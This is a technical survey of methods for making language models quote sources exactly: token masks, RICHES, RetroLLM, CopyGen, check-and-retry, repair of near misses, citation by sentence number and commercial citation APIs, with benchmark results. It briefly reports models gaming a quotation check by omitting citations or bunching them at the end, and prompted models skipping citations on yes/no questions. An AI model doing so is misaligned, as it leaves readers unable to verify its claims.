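The program always accepts a move from S1 to S3, but it accepts only 6% of proposed moves from S3 to S1. Starting from the masked distribution, ten rounds would raise the probability of S3 from 14% to 67%, and further rounds would bring it towards 74%. With ten rounds, the model has to write eleven quotations to deliver one. In the experiments, on a set of program-synthesis problems, ten rounds of this version left the distribution about five times closer to the correct one than plain masking did.

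*GrammarRL* moves the extra work to training. The model generates outputs with the mask on, and reinforcement learning rewards it according to the quality of the complete output. In principle, the model learns which first words lead to good complete outputs when the mask is on.

These experiments involved code, formal expressions and parse trees, so they don't show how much the methods would improve quotations. For a handful of passages, scoring every sentence is exact and simpler than approximating. Approximations are more useful when the model can quote from millions of documents.

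### Quoting from a whole collection: RICHES

RICHES, the system by Jain and colleagues that finds documents by quoting them, has to choose the first word of a quotation without the source text in its prompt. The model has only the question, the mask and what it learned from similar texts in training, so it has to guess how a useful sentence begins.

The model writes a few keywords freely, then a quotation, and repeats this until it can answer. Asked when the United States started using the death penalty, it first quoted a statement that capital punishment was reinstated in 1976. It recovered from this poor quotation by writing the keywords "First execution in the United States" and then quoting a statement about an execution in Jamestown in 1608.

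Within a quotation, RICHES relies on beam search. Jain and colleagues tested three beam sizes with Google's PaLM 2-M model on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with the reference answer, and the support score is another model's estimate of whether the quoted evidence supports the answer.

| Measure | Beam of 1 | Beam of 5 | Beam of 10 |
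|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 19.3 | 35.8 | 40.2 |
| Support score | 26.1 | 58.7 | 59.2 |

With a beam of one, the decoder commits to each token immediately, and answer quality is less than half what it is with a beam of ten. A beam of five gives most of the improvement.

Adding keywords to ordinary beam search lowered F1 from 37.9 to 36.9, because minor rewordings of the free text filled the beam and left no room for different quotations. Jain and colleagues then made the decoder extend free text with the single most probable token and branch only for quotations, which raised F1 to 40.2.

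The form of the source text mattered about as much. The top result contained the right answer for 20.6% of the questions when the model could quote original sentences, and for 33.9% when it could quote propositions, the short rewritten statements mentioned earlier. Original sentences often begin with something unrelated to the question. For example, one question was about the name of D.J.'s boyfriend in the television series *Full House*. The source sentence begins "The last main character added was Steve Hale" and explains who he was only after that. The matching proposition begins with "Steve Hale", which helps if the model already gives that name a fairly high probability.

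When the model could copy only original sentences, it answered that question with a sentence about an actress's films in the 1990s. Asked who holds the most world records, it quoted "As of January 2021, he has 1.7 million followers on Twitter". Both quotations are exact, and both open with words that could begin a sentence about almost anything.

Jain and colleagues also examined 50 questions that RICHES got wrong on HotpotQA, where answers require facts from more than one document. In 52% of them, the right proposition was in the index but the decoder failed to reach it. In 40%, the proposition was missing or unclear without its context, and in the remaining 8%, the evidence only partly supported the answer.

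The mask sometimes improves the choice. Without it, the model wrote that Jerry Orbach played Ben Stone in *Law & Order*. When the mask forced the model to continue "Ben Stone was played by" with a name from the collection, it correctly wrote "Michael Moriarty". This works when the model picks a good opening and the collection contains the fact.

Overall, RICHES was competitive with conventional search. On HotpotQA it reached an F1 of 41.0, against 34.2 for a system that used the same model and searched repeatedly. On MuSiQue, a harder set of the same type, the scores were 19.1 and 17.5. Jain and colleagues report gains of 15 and 11 points, but they seem to compare RICHES running on a larger model with the baseline running on the smaller one. PaLM 2-M scored 39.1 and 18.3 on the two sets when answering from memory, so the quotations gave readers evidence but didn't make the answers much better.

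All of these tests used Wikipedia, which appears extensively in language models' training data. A model would be less accurate at predicting how sentences begin in a company's maintenance manual that was not in its training data. Jain and colleagues did not test this.

### Looking ahead: RetroLLM

*RetroLLM* (Li, Jin et al., 2024) studied the same failure, called **false pruning**, in which the decoder discards the path to the right passage because of an early token. In its example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the collection contains "The capital city of France is Paris". The model writes "The capital" and then "of" instead of "city". If no sentence in the collection begins "The capital of France", the mask leads the model to write something like "The capital of America is Washington D.C."

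Li and colleagues measured how relevant partial quotations were to the question as the model wrote them. When the model could quote from all of Wikipedia, relevance fell sharply within the first 13 tokens. It fell much less when the mask allowed only quotations from relevant documents. They identify two causes. A large collection contains almost any short opening, so the mask barely restricts the model at first. Even when few options remain, the model can't predict from a short opening what the rest of the passage will contain.

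The RetroLLM system deals with the two causes separately. To narrow the options, the model first writes a few key phrases that occur in the collection, and a separate word-matching model adds more phrases. Software then ranks the documents that contain these phrases, giving rare phrases more weight. The model can quote only from the highest-ranked documents.

To give the decoder some foresight, software finds the places in those documents where the key phrases occur and cuts out a window of text around each. A relevance model scores every window against the question. During quotation, the decoder adds a bonus to each allowed token t, based on the best window that the token can lead to:

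new score of t = s(t) + λ × (highest relevance among the windows that t can lead to)

In the warranty example, a high relevance score for S3 would make "Neither" more likely at the first step. Li and colleagues set λ to 100, which makes the bonus very strong. Without the bonus, "The" is six times as likely as "Neither", but a relevance advantage of 0.018 for S3 would make them equally likely, and an advantage of 0.05 would make "Neither" about 25 times as likely as "The". With a setting like this, much of the choice depends on the relevance model, and the language model mostly copies.

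Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to use this procedure and removed parts of it to measure their effects. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers on three question sets used in training and two others.

| Version | Familiar sets | New sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full RetroLLM | 66.0 | 57.3 |
| No look-ahead | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| No added key phrases | 49.6 | 44.1 |
| No constraint | 41.6 | 31.6 |
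| Plain mask over the whole collection | 27.2 | 21.8 |

The model did worse with the plain mask than with no mask. Unmasked, it could write evidence from memory, even if no document contained it. The plain mask led it to quote real sentences about the wrong subject, and it based its answers on them.

The effect on search was similar. For questions that need only one document, the plain mask found the right evidence on the first try 15.7% of the time, compared with 56.6% for RetroLLM and 54.3% for E5, a conventional search model. When each system could return up to five passages, E5 found the evidence 74.3% of the time and RetroLLM 67.9%, although RetroLLM returned only 3.3 passages on average. RetroLLM took 786 milliseconds per question, compared with 582 for basic RAG.

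A good search system already does the first half of this remedy by narrowing the collection to a few passages. Look-ahead could still help, and it takes little computation when there are only a few dozen sentences to score.

### Three decisions in copying: CopyGen

Even when the user specifies exactly what to quote, models make mistakes at the boundaries. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, built a benchmark for this and a decoding method called CopyGen. Its four tasks all require the model to reproduce a specified stretch of its input:

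- **Contracts:** extract clauses, identified by their headings, from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and return them as JSON, a format in which programs exchange named pieces of data.
- **Literature:** return a passage from a biomedical article, given its opening words.
- **Code:** explain a block of Python briefly, then reproduce it.
- **Random strings:** copy an invented encryption key.

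An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, apart from blank lines and spaces at the ends. For code, other differences in spacing are also ignored.

Zhang and colleagues describe several kinds of error. A model can depart from the source partway through, as when one changed a capital P to lowercase inside a key. It can continue into the text after the requested passage. It can also stop too early, as when a model asked for a laboratory procedure ended after the first sentence and left out "Control cells were transfected with empty vector."

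A strict mask would prevent the drift. Restricting quotations to whole sentences would prevent only some of the overruns, and it would not prevent the missing sentence, because the model stopped at a point where the restriction allows it to stop.

CopyGen leaves the language model unchanged and adds three small trained networks, one for each decision.

1. **When to copy.** At each step, software finds the longest stretch at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. If it is at least five tokens long, the first network decides whether to start copying.
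2. **How far to copy.** The second network predicts a length, and software proposes that many tokens from the source.
3. **When to stop.** The language model scores the proposed tokens, the third network adjusts the scores, and software keeps the tokens up to the first one that fails.

The third step uses the source margin, which is the score of the next source token minus the highest score of any other token. This margin is large and positive for most correctly copied tokens, while the margins for errors cluster near zero. In a drift, the correct token scores slightly lower than another token. In an overrun, the next source token scores slightly higher than all others when the model should have stopped.

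Suppose a model has copied "The warranty covers labour for" and now gives "12" a probability of 0.5 and "one" 0.4. The margin is ln(0.4 / 0.5), or about −0.22, so a model that always takes the most probable token would write "12". CopyGen's third network can raise or lower the margin by up to 8. A small positive adjustment makes the decoder accept "one", and a negative adjustment after "year." can stop the decoder from continuing into S3.

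The adjustment has to depend on context, because drifts and true endings can have similar margins. On the three realistic tasks, adding 1 to every margin raised the average for Qwen3-8B only from 58.0% to 59.5%, whereas the trained network raised it to 72.9%.

CopyGen makes exact copying more likely but, unlike a mask, doesn't guarantee it. The model generates the first five tokens without restriction, and when the decoder rejects a whole proposal, it adjusts the scores of source tokens but leaves every other token available.

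### What the benchmark found

Zhang and colleagues tested three fairly small open models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B. The table shows the percentage of exact answers, averaged over these three models, and includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, for comparison. The rule-based mask is a simple decoder that allows only continuations found in the source. Fine-tuning means further training on several hundred examples of the same task, or 2,250 for random strings.

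| Task | No restriction | Rule-based mask | CopyGen | Fine-tuning alone | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 56.0 |
| Literature | 62.3 | 62.5 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 77.2 |
| Code | 76.9 | 89.4 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 97.4 |
| Random strings | 54.5 | 54.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 99.2 |
| Average | 51.9 | 51.6 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 82.5 |

CopyGen raised the average from 51.9% to 70.3%. The mask left it almost unchanged at 51.6%, because a 13.7-point loss on contracts cancelled out a 12.5-point gain on code, where the mask beat CopyGen.

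Zhang and colleagues attribute the zero on contracts to the JSON format, and their printed example suggests how it happens. A clause in a filing has a heading, a line break and then the text. Inside a JSON string, a line break must be written as a backslash followed by the letter n. After the heading, the mask allows only the line break in the source, so it blocks the backslash that the correct answer needs. A mask with no separate rule for closing a quotation would also block the quotation mark that ends the string, since the source continues with the next clause.

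A builder can avoid this failure by converting the source text to JSON's notation before indexing it, or by having the model quote plain text between markers and using ordinary software to put the result into JSON afterwards. The second option also keeps the original characters available for display.

It is harder to explain why the mask didn't improve the literature score. Zhang and colleagues say that rule-based methods can't reliably identify where a requested passage starts and stops. The reference answers may also contribute. In the printed literature example, the source contains the citation number "[33]" but the expected answer omits it, so an exact copy would be marked wrong. The expected answer in the contract example includes a stray document number mid-sentence, apparently from a page footer, so a model that sensibly left it out would also be marked wrong.

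These details also affect how to interpret DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 56.0% on contracts. It copied 99.2% of the random keys, so it can reproduce long strings. Its errors on contracts probably come from boundaries, line breaks and the JSON format, and one mistake in any of several clauses makes the whole answer wrong. It still scored highest of the three commercial models tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 41.8% and GPT-4.1 nano 33.3%, but both are small, older models, and the test did not include the strongest systems of late 2026.

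Fine-tuning helped more than CopyGen on average. On contracts, fine-tuning on 658 examples raised the small models from 13.7% to 95.0%, which again suggests that their errors had mostly been in the format and in where the quotation starts and stops. Adding CopyGen to the fine-tuned models raised the overall average from 91.3% to 95.2%, and nearly all of that gain came from random strings.

CopyGen also needs training examples that resemble the task. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on literature and code and tested it on contracts, Qwen3-8B scored 16.3%, the same as without CopyGen. CopyGen transferred better to literature (85.5%) and code (94.8%), where scores were close to those with matching training data.

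CopyGen is also faster because it can add many tokens in one step. Average speed rose from 59 to 901 tokens per second, but the random strings account for most of the increase. On the three realistic tasks, Qwen3-8B ran about three times as fast with CopyGen as without it in vLLM.

A builder who needs a guarantee could combine the two approaches. A strict mask would keep every quotation exact, and a trained network like CopyGen's third one could adjust the score of the closing marker so that the decoder stops after the right sentence. Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination.

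## Ways to get exact quotations without masking tokens

Builders who can't change a model's scores at every step can still get exact quotations by checking what the model writes or by letting software copy the text. They can also train the model to quote more reliably, although training alone doesn't guarantee that the quotations will be exact.

### Asking, checking and retrying

The simplest method works with any model, because the software needs only the finished text.

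1. In the prompt, the builder tells the model to copy its evidence word for word between markers and to name the passage it comes from.
2. Software takes each quotation out of the answer and searches for it in that passage.
3. If the search succeeds, the quotation stays. Otherwise the software deletes it, asks the model again or declines to answer.

A strict check ensures that no inexact quotation reaches the reader, but the model may never produce a quotation that passes. The software also has to hold back each quotation until it is complete, so the reader can't watch it appear word by word.

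Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a prompt that tells Claude to list relevant quotations, or write "No relevant quotes", before answering. This reverses GopherCite's order and lets the model base its answer on what it has quoted. But the model still writes the quotations as free text, and Anthropic recommends its citation feature instead.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often prompted quotations pass such a check. The researchers gave 222 invented clinical questions to 14 models, along with relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked for a short exact quotation after each claim. The table shows ten of the models. The second column counts only character-for-character copies, and the third also allows differences in formatting and some omissions. The last column gives the share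 of claims with at least one quotation that passed the looser check.

| Model | Exact quotations (%) | Passed looser check (%) | Claims with a passing quotation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 97.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93.0 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
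| GLM-5.2 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 90.2 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.7 | 78.8 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 66.2 | 36.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 69.0 | 56.5 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash copied all 682 of its quotations exactly. This doesn't guarantee that it always will, since a model that misquoted 0.4% of the time would have about a one in 15 chance of copying 682 quotations without an error. But with a model this reliable, a builder would rarely need the retry. Exact copying is also a poor measure of how well a model chooses evidence. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

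GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 4.3 quotations per question. If its errors were independent, about 22% of its answers would contain at least one inexact quotation. Asking again for only the faulty quotation therefore makes more sense than restarting the whole answer, as FullCite does. At GPT-5.4's error rate, a second attempt would leave about 0.3% of quotations inexact, whereas about 17% of Claude Haiku 4.5's would still be inexact after three attempts. The errors probably aren't independent, because the same unusual phrase can cause a mistake on each attempt.

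Models copy less exactly when the instruction is looser. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that drafts education plans for children with special needs. Its prompt asked for concerns in the parent's own words but didn't require exact copying. On ten test interviews, 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations matched the transcript word for word, compared with 46.9% of GPT-5.4's. The language and task differ from those in the clinical test, so the instruction may not explain all of GPT-5.4's lower score.

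A check that covers only quotations can also reward a model for leaving them out. GLM-4.7 Flash sometimes answered without citing anything. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its quotations at the end, where the reader can't tell which claim each one belongs to. The software should therefore also check that each claim has a quotation.

### How strict the check should be

A character-by-character comparison rejects a quotation that has a straight apostrophe where the source has a curly one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore allowed two kinds of difference from the source. Their software ignored the first kind, which covers capitalization, extra spaces, styles of dash and quotation mark, and leftovers such as reference numbers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 23.9% of quotations passed only because the software ignored these differences.

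The second rule accepted quotations with an ellipsis if the fragments occurred in the right order. Like the bracketed ellipses in GopherCite's prompts, this can join two exact fragments into a false statement. The rule also ignored fragments shorter than ten characters, so it would miss a short invented word between two ellipses. GPT-4.1 mini used ellipses in 7.3% of its quotations, but most of the other models almost never did, so a builder would lose little by forbidding them.

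When a quotation's formatting differs from the source's, the software can display the original characters from the matching place in the source, as it can with a mask. This is better than tolerating the difference.

### Replacing a near-miss

Repair extends this remedy to quotations with wrong words. Yeginbergen and colleagues noticed that models often miss the source by only a few words, and built a version of FullCite that replaces such a quotation with the most similar span in the document the model named. It measures similarity by the words the two texts share:

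similarity = number of different words in both texts / number of different words in either text

If the best span scores at least 0.7, the software substitutes it. Otherwise the model tries again, with the same retry limit as the masked version. In the example about schools, where the model wrote "responsive" instead of "responsible", the two sentences share 13 of 15 distinct words. The score is 0.87, so the software inserts the source sentence and keeps the rest of the answer.

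Like checking, repair needs only the finished text, and every quotation it displays is exact. But the software may attach a sentence that the model did not choose. Suppose the model tells the customer that labour is covered for two years and quotes "The warranty covers labour for two years". This shares six of eight different words with S1, a score of 0.75, but only five of nine with S2, a score of 0.56. The software therefore inserts S1, and the reader sees:

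> Claim: Labour is covered for two years.
> Quotation: "The warranty covers parts for two years."

The quotation is now exact, but the claim is still wrong and the evidence is about something else. A strict check would have rejected the original quotation, which would at least have signalled a problem.

Longer sentences leave more room for this. Two sentences of 20 different words each can differ by three words and still score above 0.7, and one of those words might be a number or "not". The formula also ignores word order, so "The buyer pays the seller" and "The seller pays the buyer" get a perfect score of 1. A cautious builder could automatically repair only spelling and punctuation, and require numbers and negations to match. For any larger change, the system should give the model the replacement and have it recheck its claim.

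### FullCite's comparison of prompting, masking and repair

Yeginbergen and colleagues ran all three versions of FullCite with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They used 580 ambiguous general-knowledge questions from ASQA, 678 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 1,519 ExpertQA questions written by experts in 32 fields. BioASQ comes with the correct evidence marked. For the other two sets, GPT-5.4-mini marked the evidence and the researchers reviewed its marks, discarding about 850 questions whose documents didn't state the evidence directly.

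The next table shows how much the quotations overlapped with the correct evidence. The score is out of 100 and falls when a quotation misses part of the evidence or includes other text.

| Model and method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompting | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, masking | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, repair | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompting | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
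| Gemma-3-12B, masking | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, repair | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Repair beat masking in all six comparisons, though by only 0.1 points on BioASQ with Gemma. Prompting beat both by about eight points in that case but came last in the other five. No method did well on BioASQ, which supplies five documents per question, compared with an average of 1.6 for ASQA. With all three methods, more than 80% of the BioASQ citations were to the first two documents.

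Much of the other two methods' gain over prompting probably comes from making the model quote at all, since prompting produced far fewer citations on ASQA. Miscopying doesn't seem to be the main reason for prompting's low scores. When Qwen quoted the correct evidence on that set, its word overlap with the evidence was 80.6% with prompting and 80.3% with masking.

The model also refused many questions with repair, though on ASQA it refused fewer than with masking (41.7% compared with about 57%). If the overlap scores leave out refusals, masking and repair were scored on easier questions. On ExpertQA, about a quarter of the citations were duplicates with either method, while none were with prompting.

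The results also show only that repair beat FullCite's implementation of masking, not masking in general. Repair avoids many of the restarts that FullCite's decoder needs, but a strict mask would avoid them too.

For comparison, Yeginbergen and colleagues tested a method in which the model writes an answer without quotations and a search program then finds source sentences to go with it. It scored 75.1 on ASQA and 32.7 on ExpertQA, higher than any version of FullCite, but only 16.8 on BioASQ. Its quotations are always exact, but the model does not choose them. On ASQA and ExpertQA, they resembled the claims less closely than FullCite's did.

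ReClaim, an earlier system, uses constrained decoding and two specially trained models, one to write claims and one to select evidence. With Qwen, it had the best result on BioASQ, 44.0, but with Gemma it scored only 10.3 on the same questions.

The researchers also scored the answers. For yes/no questions, the score combines accuracy on the two possible answers. For other questions, it measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

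| Questions | No citations | Prompting | Masking | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, factual | 12.5 | 26.7 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| BioASQ, yes/no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| BioASQ, factual | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| BioASQ, list | 30.7 | 41.8 | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| BioASQ, summary | 27.0 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 |
| ExpertQA, yes/no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 38.5 | 48.4 |
| ExpertQA, list | 17.3 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 20.2 |
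| ExpertQA, summary | 17.5 | 17.6 | 16.6 | 17.3 |

Repair again did better than masking in every row. Both methods improved on prompting for biomedical facts, lists and summaries, but did much worse than prompting on yes/no questions and on ASQA, where refusals probably lowered their scores.

Yeginbergen and colleagues regard prompting's lead on yes/no questions as an artefact, because the prompted model often answered them without citing anything. On BioASQ it cited a source for only 35.6% of these questions, against about 91% with the other two methods. The missing citations made its answers harder to verify, but the answers were still correct more often. Refusals on BioASQ were at 5% or less, too few to explain a drop from 81.8 to 63.9, which suggests that the enforced format itself led to some wrong answers.

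### Letting software copy the sentence

Both checking and repair begin with the model writing out a quotation. A builder can skip this step by numbering the source sentences and having the model write only a number.

1. Software splits the retrieved passages into sentences and labels them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. The model reads the labelled sentences and writes its answer, with a label wherever it wants to quote.
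3. Software looks up each label and inserts the stored sentence.

Asked about the café's oven, the model might write "No, because a café is a business [3]", and the software would display S3 next to it. The quotation is as exact as with a token mask because the model writes none of the quoted words. The only possible formal error is citing a label that doesn't exist, which software can easily detect.

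This requires no access to probabilities, so it works with any commercial model. It also shortens the output. S3 has seven tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token each, while its label needs a few at most. Longer sentences save more tokens, but the labels make the input slightly longer.

Selection by number also largely avoids the problem with first words, because a model that writes "3" has chosen a complete sentence it has already read. With more than nine sentences, the problem returns in a mild form, because the numbers 1 and 12 may start with the same token.

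However, a wrong number is harder to notice than a wrong word. If the model writes "2" instead of "3", the reader gets an exact copy of the wrong sentence, and a string match won't detect the mistake. The method also reproduces every error made by the program that splits the text into sentences.

Selecting sentences by number suits verbatim-only and claim-and-quote answers better than mixed ones, because it works poorly when a quotation is part of a longer sentence. A person might write that the warranty doesn't apply to an oven in "commercial use", quoting two words. Software that can insert only S3 would produce "The warranty doesn't apply to an oven in Neither period applies to commercial use." Numbering every word would allow shorter quotations, but the model would then have to give the right start and end positions and write the rest of its sentence around a label instead of the quoted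 words. A masked model writes the quoted words itself, one token at a time, so it can make what follows fit them grammatically.

### Verbatim RAG and patient records

*Verbatim RAG*, from the company KR Labs, describes an open-source system of the same name that finds relevant documents, copies passages from them and arranges these in a template to form an answer. Either a language model or a much smaller classifier can select the passages. The classifier can't misquote because it only marks the relevant parts of a text and doesn't generate any.

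*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) reports how an early version did in a competition. Systems had to answer patients' questions in at most 75 words, using evidence from their health records and citing the relevant sentences by number (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025, *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*).

For each question, Kovács and colleagues used the language model Gemma 3 27B to select the sentences and write a template, which software then filled. Their system scored 42.0 out of 100 overall, compared with 30.7 for the organisers' baseline, Llama 3.3 70B. The overall score is the average of a score for citing the right sentences and a score for resembling the reference answer.

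| Measure | Verbatim RAG | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Essential sentences that the system cited (%) | 56.8 | 21.9 |
| Cited sentences that were essential (%) | 48.1 | 71.6 |
| Citation score | 52.1 | 33.6 |
| Answer score | 31.9 | 27.8 |

Verbatim RAG beat the baseline mainly by citing more sentences. It found over twice as many of the essential sentences, but more than half of the sentences it cited weren't essential. The baseline scored higher on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual agreement between texts (57.7 against 49.0).

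Kovács and colleagues replaced the language model that selected sentences with a small classifier trained on 58,000 sentences from invented patient notes. The overall score barely changed, at 41.9. Selecting sentences may therefore not require a large model, at least when the source is a single short record.

When a filled template exceeded the competition's 75-word limit, the system's language model rewrote it, so some submitted answers attached sentence numbers to paraphrases rather than exact quotations. Designers of any product with little screen space would face the same choice between cutting sentences and rewording them.

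The templates can also introduce errors, because a language model writes them freely. One printed example opens with "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and lists three sentences copied exactly from the record. Two describe a ruptured aneurysm and the operation. The third says that the wound is healing well, which the heading wrongly presents as a reason for the surgery.

Selection remains difficult in larger collections. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applied Verbatim RAG to more than 114,000 research papers on language technology and tested extractors on 100 pairs of search queries and passages. The best extractor, a classifier with 150 million parameters, scored 53.6 out of 100 for marking the same words as human annotators. The best large language model scored 48.7.

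Scores fall short of 100 partly because the task is subjective. For the same query, the annotators marked only one 92-character sentence in a 4,700-character passage but three quarters of the text in another. They also found 53 of the 100 passages irrelevant, although the search had ranked each in its top five, so an extractor for this collection often has to return nothing.

### What the commercial interfaces promise

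The programmer Simon Willison describes Deterministic Quoting, an earlier pattern devised by Matt Yeung, in which software copies quotations so that the model can't alter them. Building it took elaborate prompts and complex code. Some companies now do part of this work in their APIs, the interfaces that let other programs use their models, but they mean different things by "citation".

Anthropic's citation feature comes closest to selection by number. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software splits plain text and PDF documents into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row. Claude writes each citation in a standard internal format, and software uses it to extract the source text and its position. The developer receives Claude's claim, with the source text in a separate field called `cited_text`.

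Anthropic doesn't charge output tokens for `cited_text`, which is consistent with the model writing only a reference. In May 2026, Anthropic stated that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". It also reported that the feature was significantly more likely than prompting to cite the most relevant quotations, but gave no figures.

The API guarantees that each citation points to a real place in a document, but not that the passage there supports the claim. It also doesn't guarantee that Claude will cite anything. Anthropic advises builders who extract a list of fields from a document to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the API guarantees neither. A prompt that asks only for JSON may produce few or no citations. In May 2026, the API rejected any request that combined citations with its feature for enforcing a JSON format.

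The guarantee also does not cover Claude's claims. Words that Claude puts between quotation marks in its own text are ordinary output and can be wrong. A builder who wants exact quotations should display `cited_text` and treat everything else as paraphrase.

The API quotes in whole sentences unless the developer supplies other chunks, such as clauses, list items or lines of a transcript. For plain text, it reports character positions, so software can highlight the sentence in the original. For PDFs, it gives only page numbers and quotes text extracted from the file, which can differ from the printed page. Claude can't cite scanned pages that have no extractable text.

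Cohere, another model developer, attaches citations to parts of the model's answer. By default, according to Cohere, the model finishes its answer before it adds the citations, so that they line up with the final text. In an example from Cohere's *Documents and Citations*, the model writes, "The tallest penguins are the Emperor penguins." The citation marks characters 29 to 46, "Emperor penguins.", and links them to a source document. An application that displayed the citation's `text` field as a quotation would be showing the model's own words. To quote the source, its builder would still have to find the supporting sentence in the document.

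OpenAI's file search tool provides even less. In the printed example, each citation has a file name, an identifier and a number, but no passage from the file. Steve, who worked on the feature at OpenAI, explains in *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API* that the number marks where the citation belongs in the answer. The reader learns which file to open but not where to look in it. A developer who wants exact quotations from this tool has to add one of the other methods.

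### Training a model to quote

Training changes how likely a model is to copy exactly. It requires examples of good quotations and access to either the model's weights or a company's training service.

In 2022, Menick and colleagues needed only 60 training steps of 128 examples each to bring GopherCite's underlying model to its 75% rate of exact quotations. They stopped early to keep the model's general abilities and the variety of its answers. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' results, several recent models do better with only a prompt.

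Training is still useful for small models that have to run on a builder's own computers. The education-plan system in *Automated IEP Generation* uses Breeze-7B, a model adapted to traditional Chinese, so that interviews can stay on a school's network. Training on 582 examples raised the model's share of exact quotations from 25.0% to 81.0%, both measured with constrained decoding that enforced the output format but not the wording of quotations. Without the format constraint, the trained model reached 87.5%.

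Those figures come from fewer than 30 quotations each, so a single quotation changes them by several points. On another 55 interviews, the trained model copied between 87% and 89% of quotations exactly. All the interviews were synthetic and generated by the same model as the training data, so real parent-teacher conversations could be harder.

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025) used Quote-Tuning to train models to quote trusted texts from their training data, without retrieved passages. They built a fast program that checks whether a stretch of text occurs in a trusted collection, and used it to measure how much of each response was quoted. They then used direct preference optimization to make the model more likely to write the response that quotes more. According to *Verifiable by Design*, this doesn't require a separate model to score the responses.

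Zhang, Marone and colleagues report up to 130% more exact quotation from high-quality documents than with the original models, with no loss in response quality. This figure measures how much the models quote, so it can't be compared with the share of GopherCite's quotations that were exact. The method is poorly suited to a private manual, because a model can't recall text it never saw in training. But a builder could apply the same reward to retrieved passages and calculate it with an ordinary string match.

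## What an exact quotation guarantees and what it leaves open

A token mask guarantees that any text a model writes in quote mode is a continuous piece of at least one retrieved passage. To prove this, we again let S be the text copied so far, C the set of retrieved passages, and F(S, C) the set of all tokens that continue S somewhere in C.

1. At the start of a quotation S is empty, so nothing in it can differ from the source.
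2. At each step the model can write only "]" or a token from F(S, C), because the mask sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. If the model writes "]", S stays the same. If it writes a token from F(S, C), the longer text is still a continuous piece of at least one passage, because F(S, C) contains only tokens for which this is true.

S therefore matches a passage after every step, even if the output breaks off in the middle of a quotation.

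This proof doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so the guarantee holds for any model, prompt or temperature. Even a model with random weights would produce exact quotations from the warranty, though it would choose them at random. Signé and colleagues therefore distinguish extractive faithfulness, which CHyD guarantees, from reasoning faithfulness, which they leave to the model. Reasoning faithfulness concerns the choice of a quotation and its link to the question.

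Software that copies sentences by number gives the same guarantee, and a strict check gives it for every quotation that passes.

### Four conditions

The proof is about tokens inside the decoder, while the reader sees characters on a screen. The guarantee reaches the reader only under these conditions:

- **The model entered quote mode.** In ordinary mode it can write anything, including invented words between quotation marks. Failures to switch modes seem to explain CHyD's few misquotations, at most about 2% of its quotations in any test. A builder can reserve a visual style, such as a shaded box, for text that the decoder recorded in quote mode.
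- **The indexed text is the text that the reader sees.** If the manufacturer revises a manual after the builder has indexed it, the model will quote the old edition exactly.
- **Decoding restores the same characters.** Otherwise spaces and punctuation can change when software turns the tokens back into text.
- **The index keeps documents apart.** If one passage ends with "Close the gas valve before" and the next begins with "lighting the pilot", a joined index would permit an instruction that neither document contains.

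*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) shows how much the second condition can matter. The project used a language model to extract facts about 409,820 species of plants, aquatic animals and pets from an encyclopedia, with a short quotation for each fact. Software was supposed to admit a fact only if its quotation appeared exactly in the source text. But when Wang searched for all 5,427,588 quotations, the search found only 90.1% of them. Either the first check was looser than its description or the two checks used different versions of the text.

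The quotation is guaranteed to match at least one source passage, but the guarantee doesn't identify which one. It therefore doesn't cover the title, author or date displayed beside the quotation. Software should take those details from the place where the quotation matches. If the same sentence occurs in two editions of a manual, the match alone can't show which edition the model was using.

### Fragments that reverse a sentence

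S3 reads "Neither period applies to commercial use." CHyD's formula allows a quotation to begin at any token, so it permits this answer to the café owner:

> Yes. The warranty [period applies to commercial use].

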